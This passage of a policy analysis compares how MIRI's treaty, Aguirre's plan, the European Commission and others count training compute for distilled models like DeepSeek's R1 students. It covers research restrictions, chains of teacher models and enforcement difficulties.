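| Scher and colleagues | 1.5 × 10^21 | 10^22 for monitoring, 10^23 for a ban | Free |
| Casper and colleagues, for a company that downloaded R1 | 1.8 × 10^21 | – | – |
| European Commission | 3.5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No presumption of systemic risk |
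| Casper and colleagues, for DeepSeek | 4 × 10^24 | – | – |
| Aguirre | 7.5 × 10^24 | 10^27 | Allowed |
| Aguirre's count with MIRI's limit | 7.5 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Prohibited |

Nobody has proposed the last combination, but a government could easily arrive at it by taking the cautious limit from one plan and the thorough accounting from the other. This would ban every model distilled from R1, since R1's training compute alone is four times over the limit. A compute threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the plan also specifies what counts toward the total.

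### Using distillation and improving it

MIRI's treaty would restrict research as well as training. Article VIII covers improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". A new division would sort this research into work that countries must monitor and work they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research.

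Distilling R1 with a published recipe isn't research of this sort, but inventing a much better recipe may be. If someone under the treaty found another tenfold saving like the one Alibaba's team got from on-policy distillation, the division would have to decide whether it counts as dramatic. Research on distilling a model for medical diagnosis would probably remain legal, because Article VIII exempts work on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities.

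A version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes the development, deployment or use of AI more efficient, whether or not the gain is dramatic. It also restricts training methods optimised for consumer hardware. The purpose of compression distillation is to make deployment more efficient, so most research on it could fall under this wording, even if using the existing methods stayed legal.

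Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend this one with an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in about

log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

One H100 can do 10^22 operations in about 117 days. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, a gap that one or two more years of progress would close. In five or six years, then, a home computer could train in four months what the treaty now bans in a data centre. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. MIRI has since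 said that newer data suggest yearly progress well above threefold.

This reasoning gives the treaty a fairly good basis for treating the use of distillation differently from research on it. Copying a leader's model saves a follower compute only once, and a compressed student stops near its teacher's level. But gains from better methods compound, so tripling efficiency every year for five years improves it by a factor of 243, and these gains apply to new frontier models as well as to copies.

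The argument is about training models at home, not running them. People can already run distilled models on a gaming graphics card, usually ones no more than a year or two behind the frontier, and Article VIII would not stop them.

Enforcing the distinction would also be hard. A researcher could test a new recipe by training a 1-billion-parameter student on 10 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1% of the monitoring threshold. MIRI has examined more than 20 ways to verify limits on research, including reviews of training code and protection for whistleblowers, and whistleblowers may be the best of these for experiments this small.

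### Chains of teachers

An inherited compute total is only as accurate as the records used to calculate it. Under Aguirre's plan, AI chips would report how much computation they perform. These reports would be enough to add up the compute used in a training run, but not to identify who or what wrote the training text. They therefore couldn't be used to distinguish a student of a student of a frontier model from a model trained on library books.

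The problem arises even when nobody distils on purpose. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's training data may have included text from other companies' models. On a literal reading of Aguirre's definition, those models' training compute would count towards the totals for R1 and every model distilled from it. His definition sets no minimum share, so one unedited chatbot answer among trillions of tokens would add as much compute to the total as 800,000 reasoning traces. After a few generations, every new model would inherit the training compute of nearly all the others, and their totals would be too similar to distinguish them.

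A drafter could partly fix this by ignoring teachers that generated less than, say, 1% of the training tokens. Under the other two sets of rules, tracing stops earlier. Casper and colleagues leave out downloaded models and data partly because their origins are often unknown, and the European Commission leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell from other public text. Inherited totals are most practical where a company distils its own model, because it has all the records. Casper and colleagues would require developers to put those records into an itemised report that a regulator can audit.

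They would also set a separate cost threshold. Text written by people takes much less computation than text from a model but costs much more. If a company hired people to read and rewrite R1's traces to avoid Aguirre's count, it would pay at least $11 million at $50 an hour, which could exceed a cost threshold.

### Weak students with large totals

Training compute is useful to regulators because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Inheritance breaks that link because a student's total under Aguirre's rule includes its teacher's and is therefore always larger, yet a compressed student is normally weaker. DeepSeek's smallest R1 student, for example, would have a higher total than R1 despite being far worse at mathematics. The models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 would have inherited all of its training compute, though they mainly copied its style.

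Counting the teacher's training compute toward the copy does little harm if the limit is high, but under MIRI's limit, a company would break the law by using 50,000 of R1's replies to train a model that sorts letters.

Keep the Future Human partly answers this objection. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that are all three of highly general, capable and autonomous, meaning that their developers would pay for harm even if they weren't careless. Developers can avoid this liability by showing either that a model's total training compute is at most a tenth of the caps or that the model is weak, narrow or passive. A letter sorter with an enormous inherited total could still use the second defence.

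Another option is to give a student the largest total among its ancestors instead of the sum. The example student would then count as 4 × 10^24, the same as R1, which fits the claim that a copy is at most about as capable as its teacher. This method would give too low a figure for a student of several specialists, which can do things that none of its teachers could, so the sum is safer for such students.

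Compute may not be the right measure for copies. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they use FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. That reason is much weaker for compression distillation, because the teacher already exists and a regulator can test it for dangerous abilities before anyone trains the student. The results give a rough ceiling on the student's abilities, as long as the student's starting model is weaker than the teacher.

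Any compute count is hard to enforce on training runs this small. A commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100, could be enough for superintelligence, and argued that a plan should not depend on a limit that low because it would be very impractical to enforce. The example student took only 15 times as much compute. Whether or not the teacher's compute counted, a regulator would mostly have to rely on what the developer chose to declare.
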